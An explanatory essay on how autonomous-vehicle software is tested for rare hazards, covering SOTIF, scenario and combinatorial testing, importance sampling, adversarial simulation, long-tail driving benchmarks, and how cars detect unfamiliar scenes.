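The record of failures also has to distinguish between types of failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that either lets the car's plan go ahead or intervenes. It can fail by intervening for no reason or by missing a real danger. If the log records only that the monitor failed four times in 50,000 decisions, the assessor can't tell how many of the four were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such a log even when they try to use it cautiously.

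### Known and unknown hazards

Developers can't encounter every hazard by driving on the road, so they also search for hazards deliberately. The main standard for this is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF. It covers cars that work as designed but whose design isn't good enough, either because the specification has a gap or because a component can't perform well enough. Often the weakness does no harm until a triggering condition, such as low sun or standing water, exposes it. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a sensor that stops working.

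SOTIF sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The developers want to shrink both hazardous areas, but Area 3 is harder because they don't know what is in it. A hazardous scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2 when they discover it, and to Area 1 once they have fixed the problem and tested the fix. Flooded roads with high speed limits were probably in Area 3 for Waymo, then moved to Area 2 when somebody noticed the flaw that led to the recall.

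*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a program that automatically searches for Area 3 scenarios in a simulator. The program lays out clutter, narrow passages and obstructed views on a grid, and flags a layout when the navigation software breaks a safety limit. Engineers then work on the flagged layouts. The program can't find a hazard that its grid can't represent, such as a slippery floor if the grid records only the positions of objects.

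Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain how the standard turns the remaining risk into a test distance, using the standard's example of emergency brakes that come on for no reason. Such braking must not happen more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If drivers in some country covered 700 billion kilometres a year and had 350,000 rear-end collisions, they would have one per 2 million kilometres. By the same formula as before, test cars would need to drive about 6 million kilometres without any such braking.

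That is feasible for emergency brakes, but the same calculation gives impractically long distances for cars that drive themselves. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of another standard that suggests a Level 3 system could have about as much road testing as a current Level 2 system. They also looked for ways to reduce road testing. Every method they found had a missing step or some other serious weakness, and none could replace road testing completely.

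### From a sentence to a test run

Most deliberate testing uses scenarios. ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022) provides guidance for such testing on limited-access highways. A typical scenario starts as a sentence: "On a motorway, a car cuts in ahead of the automated car, which has a lorry behind it." A person can picture this, but a simulator needs numbers. Engineers therefore choose the quantities that matter and give each a range, and then pick one value from every range for a single run:

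| Quantity | Range | One test run |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car and the lorry | 70–90 km/h | 90 km/h |
| Speed of the car cutting in | 50–90 km/h | 54 km/h |
| Gap ahead when it enters the lane | 5–60 m | 20 m |
| Time it takes to change lanes | 2–6 s | 3 s |
| Gap to the lorry behind | 10–60 m | 25 m |
| Response time of the lorry driver | 0.5–2.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Braking of the lorry | 3–6 m/s² | 4 m/s² |

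Suppose the automated car responds after half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared until it matches the speed of the car in front. It comes within 5 metres of that car, and the lorry behind comes within 7.5 metres of it, so it passes the test. If the lorry starts only 15 metres behind, it hits the automated car at about 16 km/h. Braking more gently, at 3.5 metres per second squared, would have avoided hitting either vehicle, though with only 0.7 metres to spare in front and 1.8 metres behind. A test without the lorry would not have shown that braking harder could be worse.

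With ten values for each of the seven quantities, there are 10 million possible runs. At 30 seconds each, they would take nine and a half years on one simulator running in real time. Developers can use many computers, but this is one scenario out of hundreds or thousands. And the runs reveal only failures that depend on these seven quantities. None of them would include the lorry's load sliding forward under braking, or the car cutting in while towing another on a long rope.

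### Covering the combinations

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of runs by not testing every combination of features. The 40 yes/no features in the earlier example have about 1.1 trillion combinations. Many faults need only two features to occur together, such as low sun and a wet road, and nine tests are enough to include every pair of values for any two features.

In the first test, all 40 features are "no". In the other eight, each feature is "yes" five times, and no two features use the same five tests. There are 56 ways to choose five tests out of eight, so there are enough for 40 features. For any two features, the nine tests then include all four combinations:

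- Both are "no" in the first test.
- Both are "yes" in at least two of the others, because two choices of five tests out of eight must overlap.
- Each is "yes" at least once while the other is "no", because their choices differ.

Nine tests can miss a fault that occurs only when three features are present together, such as low sun, a wet road and a cyclist. Fewer than 30 tests are enough to include every set of three values, but the number grows quickly for larger sets. To include every combination of any ten features, engineers need at least 1,024 tests.

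Testing pairs of conditions also misses details when each condition is recorded only as "yes" or "no". A test with a lorry behind the car counts as covering "lorry behind", whether the gap is 25 metres or 15. A car that passes with low sun and a wet road at one speed may still fail at a higher one. Engineers who test every pair still can't tell how often the car will crash, because the tests don't reflect how common each combination is on the road.

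Real lists of features are long. When SwRI, a research institute in Texas, applied the method to an automated shuttle and an off-road military vehicle, it sometimes got hundreds of thousands of possible scenarios, so its engineers scored and sampled them. NIST, the American standards institute, also has a tool that measures which combinations an existing set of tests includes. NIST suggests this may be the only way to judge whether tests of machine-learning systems are adequate, since the usual measure, how much of the program's code the tests run, doesn't apply to many learned components.

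Developers can check recorded driving in a similar way. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, ask whether the scenarios collected from driving data cover all relevant aspects of a car's operational design domain. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes labelling each piece of a fleet's log with one of 21 behaviours and the conditions at the time. Developers could then see, for instance, that their cars have never merged in fog, but they couldn't tell whether the log lacks a behaviour that isn't on the list.

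### Importance sampling

A developer who wants a crash rate, and not just a list of failures, can use importance sampling. The simulator produces dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road, and the developer then gives each crash less weight to make up for it. If a situation *x* has probability p(x) on the road and q(x) in the test, the estimated crash rate after *n* runs is

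(1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all runs that ended in a crash.

Suppose that one cut-in in a thousand is very close, and that the car crashes in 1 per cent of the close ones and never in the others. Its true crash rate is one per 100,000 cut-ins. If the simulator generates close cut-ins as often as they occur on the road, 1,000 runs will include about one close cut-in and almost certainly no crash. If half of the runs are close cut-ins instead, 1,000 runs will include about 500 close cut-ins and about five crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 5 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 100,000, which matches the true rate. Without importance sampling, the developer would need about 500,000 runs to see five crashes.

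The estimate depends on the accuracy of p. If close cut-ins are twice as common as the developer believes, the true crash rate is twice the estimate, and more runs will not correct the error. Salako and Muhammad note that methods of this kind typically need a validated simulation, detailed data or fully specified prior beliefs.

The method also depends on knowing which situations are dangerous. Suppose an unsuspected fault also makes the car crash in one of every 100,000 ordinary cut-ins, which doubles the true crash rate. With only 500 ordinary runs, there is a 99.5 per cent chance that the fault never appears and the estimate misses half of the risk. If it does appear, that one crash has a weight of about 2, and the estimate is about 100 times too high.

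### Dense reinforcement learning

On a real road, a crash may follow from a series of moves by several vehicles, so it is much harder to decide which moves to make more common. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide this. They started with a model of ordinary traffic built from recorded driving. The network controls the other vehicles, which mostly drive normally but occasionally make a dangerous move when it could lead to a crash. The researchers track how likely each move would have been in ordinary traffic so they can weight the crashes as in importance sampling.

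Reinforcement learning has trouble with this task because almost nothing happens in most of the training data. If only one moment in 10,000 affects whether there is a crash, the useful signal disappears among the other 9,999. The researchers removed the moments that weren't critical and joined up the rest, so the network learned only from critical moments, which is why the name includes "dense".

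The researchers then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, on a highway track and an urban track in Michigan. The other vehicles existed only in a simulation connected to the car's software, so a dangerous move could end in a simulated crash without damaging anything. The researchers reported that the method estimated the crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic would.

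The speed-up applies to crashes in the researchers' traffic model, so it would be misleading to use it to reduce the 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000. A short drive on a track can't measure how well that model matches American roads. The method uses recorded traffic to test a car, and produces an estimated crash rate and examples of crashes. It can't reveal failures to detect other vehicles, because the simulation supplied their positions. It also can't reveal hazards that the traffic model doesn't contain, such as a flooded underpass.

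### Separating avoidable from unavoidable crashes

Simulated drivers that try to cause crashes can easily cause ones that even a good driver couldn't avoid, such as by swerving into the automated car's side from two metres away. These crashes don't show how well the automated car drives. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore trained their simulated drivers to cause crashes that a good driver would have avoided.

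The CARS program starts with recorded traffic. At each step it finds the vehicle best placed to create a conflict, and a learned model steers that vehicle to cause one while keeping its movements physically plausible. If there is a crash, the program replays the encounter with a model of the careful and competent driver from UN Regulation No. 157. The crash counts against the automated car only if the model driver would have avoided it.

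By that standard, the automated car could have avoided 88.7 per cent of the crashes in city traffic, about twice the share for the best rival method. But the figure depends on the model driver used, and was 79.7 per cent with a Japanese model and 97.1 per cent with one based on RSS. All three model drivers would have avoided 73.8 per cent of the crashes, while 2.2 per cent were unavoidable for all of them. At German roundabouts, the main figure fell to 57.5 per cent. One likely reason is that the model drivers respond by braking, which helps less when vehicles approach from the side.

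These percentages are shares of the crashes that CARS produced, not crash rates, and the cars under test ran research software. The attacker always started the conflict, even in crashes classed as "avoidable". CARS gives engineers a set of crashes worth studying, but it can't reveal failures that involve no hostile vehicle, such as driving into a flood. Engineers may also pay too little attention to a crash that a model driver couldn't avoid by braking, if a better driver would have slowed down much earlier.

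### Reconstructed human crashes

Developers can test automated cars in simulations of real crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo was operating, and replaced one of the vehicles with a simulated Waymo car. The simulated car avoided the crash in all 52 simulations where it replaced the vehicle that had started the conflict. In another 39 simulations, it replaced the vehicle that had to respond. It avoided 82 per cent of those crashes and made another 10 per cent less severe. In the remaining 8 per cent, another vehicle struck it from behind.

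The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because many fatal crashes start with a driver who is drunk, speeding or running a red light, and software that obeys the law won't start those. A fairer comparison is with a driver who makes none of these mistakes. Waymo's researchers modelled such a driver, called NIEON, who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict. In a 2022 follow-up study of cases in which the car had to respond, the model driver prevented 62.5 per cent of the crashes and the Waymo software 75 per cent. The comparison is demanding, because no real person is always attentive, but the set of crashes was small, and Waymo built both the driver model and the software.

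Reconstruction uses crash records and the driving software to judge what would have happened if the software had been driving. That judgement depends on a model of how the other people would have reacted. Salako and Muhammad describe the same problem with interventions on the road, where a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that the braking was necessary. More importantly, reconstruction can reveal failures only in situations where humans crashed. The traffic break on Interstate 280 would never have appeared in crash records, because human drivers stayed behind the patrol cars.

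### Mining fleet data

A fleet's recordings don't have this limitation, but there are too many for people to watch. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) says the company receives daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles. Its tool Meteor searches them for recurring failures. If the driving software misses a low object on the road, Meteor proposes an explanation, such as that the software gives too little weight to small objects that blend into the surface. It then writes search queries, collects similar scenes and checks whether the software has trouble with those too. If it does, the scenes become training material. A second tool, Genario, makes synthetic versions of them with different objects, weather and light.

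Mobileye has Meteor skip what it calls "black swan" events, combinations so unusual that they essentially never repeat. This is a sensible use of effort, but it leaves out much of a heavy tail. In Koopman's World B, Meteor would find hardly any repeats unless many of the surprises were of the same kind. Mobileye hasn't published how many failures the tool finds or misses, and its description of the tool is also an advertisement.

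In *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to rank recorded traffic scenes by how dangerous the next few seconds are likely to be. Given one hazardous scene and one harmless one, it ranked the hazardous one higher about 79 per cent of the time. This can save reviewers a lot of work, but they would still miss hazards if they watched only the highest-ranked scenes. The network receives a map and the movements of road users, so it would be unlikely to detect a washed-out road before cars reacted to it.

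All such tools find failures that left a trace in the recordings. If a car drives past a hidden danger and nothing happens, there may be no trace to find.

### Generated worlds

Developers can also generate situations that no car has recorded. In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which adapts Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive scenes. A developer can describe a scene in words, change the layout of the road and traffic, or choose a different path for the car. The model then generates what the car's cameras and lidar would detect, and the scene keeps developing as the car drives. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant on the road and a flooded street. Because Genie 3 was trained on a huge collection of videos, the model can simulate things Waymo's cars have never encountered.

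Other companies have built similar systems. The British company Wayve presented GAIA-3 in December 2025. It can change the car's path in a recorded drive while keeping the rest of the scene the same, so engineers can ask what would have happened if the car had braked later. Tesla has shown a simulator that generates video for all of its cars' cameras and responds to the software's steering. NVIDIA offers its Cosmos models to other developers. Waymo's model differs mainly in generating lidar data as well as video, which matters for cars that rely on both lidar and cameras.

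A model can generate a convincing picture of a flood but simulate its effect on a car incorrectly. Most videos of cars in water probably show cars getting through, so a model that has learned from them may let a simulated car through water that would carry a real one away. A developer can check this against floods whose depth and outcome somebody measured, but no one has such measurements for most of the strange scenes developers want these models to generate. The developer also doesn't know from the generated scenes how often such situations occur on real roads. If an elephant appears in one test in ten, the developer can't tell how much weight to give a crash with it, and so can't turn the results into a crash rate. And the model generates what somebody asks for, or variations on what it has learned, so someone still has to think of situations as unusual as an elephant on the road.

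### Situations outside every description

Every method except driving on real roads can test only situations drawn from a range that some person or model has described. That description may be a table of seven quantities, a list of 40 features, a traffic model, a file of old crashes or the contents of a million videos. The larger ranges include many situations that nobody listed, and learned generators may well produce some that their makers did not expect. But testers cannot tell from the range alone how much of what happens on real roads it leaves out.

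Developers can keep looking for untested situations after release, when cars encounter situations that no one described. SOTIF requires a process for monitoring cars in the field, and Betschinske and colleagues note that this includes checking whether the estimate of the remaining risk at release was accurate. However, passengers and bystanders bear the risk while the developers learn, so monitoring is much easier to defend if most hazards first appear as near misses and somebody notices the near misses.

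Releasing cars in stages limits that risk. Suppose a flaw causes a dangerous event once per million miles, the developers need a month to fix it, and each car drives 50,000 miles a year. A fleet of 10,000 cars would have about 42 such events in that month, while a fleet of 100 would probably have none or one. But the small fleet would take about ten weeks, on average, to encounter the flaw. It might drive for decades without encountering one that appears once per billion miles, so developers may not discover such a rare flaw until the fleet is large.

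The question is then how fast to expand. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies and rules that regulators revise on a schedule as evidence comes in. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues that ties each stage of expansion to a prediction about a limited period ahead. In a simpler calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand, a fleet that has driven *n* miles without a failure has a chance of n/(n + m) of driving another *m* without one. After 10 million failure-free miles, the chance is 91 per cent for the next million but only 9 per cent for the next 100 million. Each stage can therefore justify a somewhat larger one, but not a jump to the whole country. The calculation has to start again, at least in part, when the software or the city changes.

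Developers can also use the Good-Turing method to estimate how much they still haven't seen, but they need a log of surprises from real roads. If they use simulator data instead and new kinds of failure stop appearing, they have learned only that the simulator has few new kinds left to produce, and real roads could still produce many more.

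## What long-tail benchmarks show about current driving models

Companies keep most of their test results private, so outside researchers compare driving models on public benchmarks, which are fixed collections of scenes with a rule for scoring what a model does in them. Older benchmarks contain mostly routine driving. In nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore, driving straight and ordinary turns make up about 90 per cent of the manoeuvres, so a model can do well without handling anything unusual. Since 2025, several teams have published benchmarks made up mainly of rare scenes. These benchmarks test research software and publicly available models, not the software used in driverless taxi fleets.

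### Who decides that a scene is rare

*WOD-E2E* (2025) describes a Waymo dataset of 4,021 segments, about 12 hours of driving. Waymo chose situations that it says occur less than 0.03 per cent of the time. At exactly that rate, a taxi driving ten hours a day would encounter about one such ten-second segment daily. Some of these scenes may therefore be far more common than the once-in-a-billion-miles surprises in Koopman's World B.

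Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, introduce KITScenes LongTail, a set of one thousand nine-second scenes from south-western Germany. They looked for road closures, accidents, construction zones and bad weather, and used the nuScenes dataset to decide what else counted as rare. Night driving and overtaking at more than 100 km/h both qualified, although German drivers are used to them, because about 88 per cent of nuScenes takes place by day and its speeds reach only about 60 km/h.

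Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to make the first selection of clips for *nuReasoning*. The model rated the difficulty of front-camera clips from the self-driving company Motional on a scale from 1 to 10. Human experts reviewed only the clips rated 5 or higher, so they never saw a clip if the model failed to recognise its hazard. They confirmed 82 per cent of the clips they reviewed as rare scenes. The team also kept a clip only if something unusual changed how the recorded car drove, which leaves out hazards that the car passed without reacting. The final set has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each from several American cities.

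*Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark called SemanticPlan. To build it, annotators instead drew on their own driving experience to list about 80 types of rare situation. The team dropped those that its simulator could not easily reproduce, such as snow-covered roads, potholes and small debris, and built over 230 scenarios from the more than 50 types that remained.

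*Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) covers only work zones. Its dataset, ROADWork4D, contains 4,244 scenes from 17 American cities, reconstructed from dashcam videos.

### Scoring when several answers are acceptable

If a branch blocks half the lane, a driver can reasonably wait or go round it. A score that only measures the distance from the recorded driver's path penalises whichever choice that driver didn't make. Waymo therefore had people rate several possible paths in each scene out of 10. A model's path gets a high Rater Feedback Score if it stays close to a path the raters scored highly.

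Wagner and colleagues give each scene three reference paths of different kinds, with fixed values:

| Kind of path | Points |
|---|---|
| Like the expert's | 10 |
| Right manoeuvre, wrong speed | 7 |
| Reasonable, but ignores the instruction | 4 |
| Leaves the road without crashing | 1 |
| Crashes | 0 |

For the first three kinds, the score also depends on how closely the model's path matches the reference. If a model told to turn left does so too slowly, and its path has a similarity of 0.75 to the "wrong speed" path, it gets 0.75 × 7, or 5.25 points. A path that resembles none of the references normally gets 3.5. Jerky or winding paths lose up to two points.

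Huang and colleagues use a formula:

score = no collision × on the road × (0.3 progress + 0.2 comfort + 0.5 likeness to the recorded driver)

The first two terms multiply everything else, so a smooth ride can't make up for a crash. But half of the part in brackets depends on how closely the driving matches one driver's, so a model that makes a different, equally safe choice loses points.

### Open loop and closed loop

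The Waymo, KITScenes and nuReasoning tests are open-loop. The model receives a recording up to a certain moment and proposes a path for the next five seconds. The scoring program then compares that path with the reference paths or the recording. The car never drives the proposed path, so if the model proposes pulling out in front of a cyclist, the cyclist in the recording carries on as before.

An open-loop test also can't show how errors build up. A heading error of one degree puts a car at 50 km/h about 1.2 metres off its path after five seconds. On the road, the car might correct the error, or it might reach a position unlike any in its training data and drift further.

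In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the car along the chosen path, computes what its sensors would now detect, and passes this to the model, which chooses the next move. This requires a simulated world and assumptions about how other people behave, and both can be wrong. Wagner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between their open-loop score and a closed-loop one. Distance from the expert's path alone had a weaker correlation of −0.45 (negative because a larger distance is worse). Their open-loop score still leaves about two-thirds of the variation in the closed-loop score unexplained.

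ROADWork4D supports closed-loop tests. Ghosh and colleagues checked which reconstructions were good enough by replaying the human driver's trip in the simulator. These drivers had got through without incident, so a penalty probably meant an error in the reconstruction or the map. They kept the 2,201 scenes that scored above 90 out of 100. The check may also have removed some of the more unusual work zones, since the scoring program penalises hard braking even when it is the right response.

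The team then tested several planners, programs that choose the car's path. When the other road users replayed their recorded movements, the results were:

| Planner | Method | Score out of 100 | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | learned | 17.7 | 4.3% |
| Diffusion Planner | learned | 24.0 | 51.8% |
| Pluto, learned part only | learned | 32.7 | 10.5% |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 53.0 | 2.2% |
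| Pluto | learned, with rule-based safety check | 57.5 | 4.7% |

Rules did better here than learning alone, which counts against the view that cars must move away from "if this, then that" rules. But the rule-based planner mainly avoided crashing. It can't change lanes, which cones in a work zone often require. Removing all moving traffic raised its score only from 53.0 to 56.4, so most of the difficulty came from the layout of cones and barriers. The planners were also given the positions of objects, so the test doesn't show whether a car would have detected the cones with its own cameras, which matters for the work-zone failures of real fleets.

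SemanticPlan uses a language model to play some of the other road users. Each gets a role, such as a pedestrian who dashes across the road to catch a bus, and chooses a new action every two seconds. The simulator turns the action into physically plausible movement. In ten scenario types that the researchers could check automatically, these road users did what the scenario required 89 per cent of the time.

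The best planner in the collision scenarios, a hybrid of rules and learning, scored 0.65 out of 1. Diffusion Planner made the most progress along its route, at 0.94, but scored only 0.43 for safety. To save computing time, Gu and colleagues generated the simulated people's movements in advance and replayed them for every planner, so the pedestrians don't react if the car brakes.

They do react in a second set of scenarios, where a car may have to obey a traffic officer, or honk to get someone to move, but not honk at medical staff. A simple car-following program scored 0.35 there, and 0.39 with a language model advising it. When the researchers also let the language model order the car to stop, the penalty for entering places it should have avoided fell from 0.56 to 0.15. But the car stopped so often that its overall score dropped to 0.31.

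### Models that write out their reasoning

A reasoning model generates a short text about the scene before it produces a path. For example, it might write that the right side of the lane is closed ahead, so the car should slow down and steer slightly left. In Nvidia's Alpamayo models, which work this way, one part writes the text and another, the decoder, produces the path. The decoder can probably use the camera images as well as the text. The hope is that such a model can work out what to do in a scene unlike any in its driving data. People might also be able to tell from the text when the software has misunderstood a scene, a warning that end-to-end models otherwise lack.

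On KITScenes, the reasoning models Alpamayo 2 and Alpamayo 1.5 scored 5.06 and 4.69 out of 10, while three models that don't reason in text scored between 2.74 and 3.52. Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes, but another reasoning model, AutoVLA, scored only 3.13, lower than two of the models that don't reason in text. The models also differ in many ways other than reasoning. Even Alpamayo 2 had a median score of 3.5, the score for a path that matches none of the references.

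Huang and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment. They trained several versions of one model on the same clips and varied only whether each version also learned from written explanations of the scene, the driver's decision and what would have happened otherwise. Training on the explanations raised the model's score from 65.0 to 73.1 and reduced its average distance to the recorded path from 1.94 to 1.56 metres. None of the versions wrote out reasoning while driving.

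Huang and colleagues also trained a version that wrote out its reasoning before each decision. It scored 70.2, compared with 70.9 for the corresponding version that did not, and took 1.7 seconds per decision instead of 0.2. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 24 metres in 1.7 seconds. In this experiment, learning from explanations helped, but writing them out before each decision made decisions slower and did not improve the score.

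Wagner and colleagues found much the same by altering models that were already trained. When they hid the text from Alpamayo 2's decoder, its score rose slightly, from 5.06 to 5.10. When they made the text nonsensical, the paths got only moderately worse. The text Alpamayo writes just before it steers is therefore probably not what makes it better than the older models.

They also checked whether the models did what their text said. A program extracted four actions from each text, one for steering and one for speed in each of two periods, and compared them with the path. In Alpamayo 2, all four matched in only 14 per cent of scenes, compared with 50 per cent in the most consistent of the ten models. The 14 per cent is low partly because it counts only scenes where all four matched. Of Alpamayo 2's individual actions, 56 per cent matched, and if matches were independent, all four would match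 in only 10 per cent of scenes. Still, an engineer who reads "slow down and steer left" can't count on the car doing both.

In eight of the ten models, the text contained the better plan, and the average score rose when a simple program carried out the stated actions. Both Alpamayo models did worse this way, with Alpamayo 2 falling to 4.69, perhaps partly because a few words for steering and speed leave out a lot of detail. Even the human expert's driving scored only 5.93 when it was reduced to the same words and carried out by the same program.

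Alpamayo 1.5 did poorly on nuReasoning, scoring 50.5 points to AutoVLA's 59.1, but unlike its rivals, it had not trained on that dataset. The two models were almost equal at avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Most of the gap arose because AutoVLA drove more like the recorded driver, so the gap is weak evidence that Alpamayo drove less safely.

### Training on synthetic rare clips

Dashcams have filmed a great many rare events, but a model such as Alpamayo needs views from several cameras. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLongTail*, built a generator that estimates the car's movement from the front video and then creates the missing views to match. The researchers used these clips for training, whereas safety testers use generated worlds to look for failures. They gave an earlier model, Alpamayo R1, additional training and ran it in a closed-loop simulator on rare events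 such as work zones, cyclists and uncommon vehicles:

| Additional training | Score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 randomly chosen clips | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| The same, plus real rare clips from several cameras | 0.764 | 0% |
| The same, plus the rare clips with generated views | 0.748 | 0% |

The generated views worked almost as well as real ones. However, most of the improvement apparently came from the random clips, which were not selected for rarity. The percentages also seem to be based on few collisions. Liu and colleagues mention 53 test events, but the rates look like fractions of about 18 (11.1 per cent is two in 18). If so, the rare clips prevented about two collisions.

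Adding rare clips made from Waymo's front-camera videos improved the results for cyclists, work zones and uncommon vehicles, but worsened them at complex intersections. The overall collision rate rose to 5.6 per cent, though the rise may reflect a single event. Liu and colleagues attribute the worse results to a mismatch, because Waymo's clips included few of the intersections with cones or people directing traffic that were common in the other data. Adding rare clips therefore doesn't necessarily help if they show the wrong kinds of rare situations. The generator also only adds camera angles to events that somebody filmed, so it can't supply new events.

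### Threats that a high score can hide

*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a high Rater Feedback Score on Waymo's scenes means safe driving. In its method, FluidTest, people compare a model's path with the one the human expert drove and judge whether the model's path adds a threat. AI agents then sort the threats into 32 kinds, based on California's driver handbook, and human reviewers settle the doubtful cases.

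Across 151 scenes, the driving models Poutine and RAP added a threat in 65 per cent and 51 per cent respectively. Poutine's paths were closer to the expert's on average, but that didn't make it safer. Of the paths that raters scored in the highest band, 40 per cent still added a threat.

Some of the perfect scores show how this happens. In one scene, the expert yields to a cyclist and the model doesn't, but the model still gets 10 out of 10 because the raters had given 10 to another path that doesn't yield. In another, the expert waits at an intersection for the full five seconds, while RAP creeps forward into possible cross traffic and also gets 10. The third error comes from the scoring formula, which counts a path heading for the edge of the road on a sharp turn as close enough to a good one.

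About half of the 65 per cent is what the researchers class as low-quality driving, so the figure is not a crash rate. Threats of collision appear in 17 per cent of Poutine's paths and 9 per cent of RAP's. Annotators were told to count possible future risks, and they typically spent about five seconds on a scene. The three annotators from the research team agreed about 79 per cent of the time, and the two outsiders were less consistent. The method also uses the expert's choice as the standard.

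Sun and colleagues add that a good measure should identify the same scenes as hard for different models. Of the 63 scenes in which the annotators found an added threat from RAP, 46 (73 per cent) were also on Poutine's list, compared with an overlap of only 25 per cent for the worst tenth of scenes by rater score. But Poutine's list contained 80 of the 151 scenes, so chance alone would produce an overlap of about 53 per cent. For the worst half of scenes by rater score, the overlap is 70 per cent, against 50 by chance. FluidTest's advantage on this point is therefore small, although its examples of dangerous paths with perfect scores don't depend on this comparison.

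### When models train on the list

A scene is no longer novel to a model that has trained on it, so benchmark organisers hide part of their data. Waymo withheld the labels of its test scenes for a 2025 competition, Huang and colleagues keep 1,000 clips private, and Sun and colleagues plan a test server whose hidden scenes change over time. Hiding data makes it harder for a model to memorise the answers, but the hidden clips mostly show the same kinds of scene as the public ones. If a model trains on hundreds of work zones and then handles a hidden one, it has learned something useful about work zones, but this does not show that it could handle a kind of scene missing from its training.

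Scores on nuReasoning depend considerably on whether a model has trained on similar situations. One model scored 52.6 when trained on NAVSIM, an older benchmark of mostly ordinary driving, and 65.0 when trained on nuReasoning's own clips without the written explanations. Different cameras may explain part of that gap. When the researchers limited work zones to a fifth of the training clips, their best model's score fell from 73.1 to 68.1, but this also reduced the total training data.

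Researchers could test for novelty more directly by leaving a whole kind of scene, such as work zones, out of training and then testing the model only on those scenes. ROADWork4D comes close to this, because the planners it tested had been trained on ordinary fleet data, which probably contained few work zones. When Ghosh and colleagues then trained PlanTF on ROADWork4D scenes from a single city, its score across all 17 cities improved. With scenes from every city, it roughly matched Diffusion Planner, which had not been trained on any of them. As developers add work zones to their training data, the benchmark will measure how well they prepared for work zones, and researchers will need another kind of scene to test for novelty.

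A long list of rare scenes helps a driving model with scenes not on the list only to the extent that skills carry over from one kind of scene to another. For example, a model that has learned to avoid a sofa in the road might also avoid a wardrobe. Hidden test clips can't show whether skills carry over this way if the clips contain only familiar kinds of scenes.

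## What a car does when it meets something it was not designed for

A car can still behave safely in an unfamiliar kind of scene if it detects that something is wrong and responds cautiously. Developers design it to check whether conditions are still within its operational design domain and to estimate how familiar the scene is. These checks have to flag a possible problem before the car can respond by slowing down, requesting advice from a person, or stopping if nothing else works.

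### Checking the conditions and the car

A car can check its position on the map, estimate fog from how much of its lidar's light comes back, and estimate grip from how much its wheels slip. If a reading falls outside the permitted range, the car should leave the area or stop.

A car may find out that a bend is icy only when its wheels slip, and by then it may be unable to slow down. Within minutes, a change in the weather can also put a whole city outside the conditions the cars were designed for, so that hundreds of them need somewhere to stop at the same time.

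Cars also monitor their own hardware and software. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until October 2023, ranked faults in five "degraded states", which Cruise (2024) published as part of a crash investigation:

| State | Fault | What the car could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | Finish its shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under tighter limits if needed, and return for repair |
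| 3 | Fault that put its driving at risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually while steering clear of places such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in its lane |

The more serious the fault, the less choice the car had about where to stop. These states cover malfunctions, but a car that is working properly can still misread a scene.

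### Recognising an unfamiliar scene

The easiest sign of doubt to measure is a network's own confidence, but it is unreliable. A network that classifies objects typically gives each class a score z and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(class) = e^z(class) / (sum of e^z over all classes)

Suppose the network can label objects only as cars, pedestrians or signs, and gives a horse-drawn hay cart scores of 5, 1 and 0. Raising e to the power of each score gives 148, 2.7 and 1, so the probability of "car" is 148/(148 + 2.7 + 1), or 98 per cent. The three probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, so the 98 per cent means only that the cart looks more like a car than like a pedestrian or a sign.

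Engineers can instead train several networks on the same recordings, each from a different random starting point, and compare their outputs. If five networks put the chance that the lane ahead is free at 95, 40, 80, 15 and 60 per cent, the disagreement is a reason for the car to slow down. Another method reduces each scene to a few hundred numbers and measures how much they differ from the numbers for scenes in the training data.

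Both methods can miss a novel situation. The five networks may all make the same mistake, because they learned from the same recordings. A scene can also closely resemble the training data but require different behaviour, as with water over a washed-out road or patrol cars holding back traffic.

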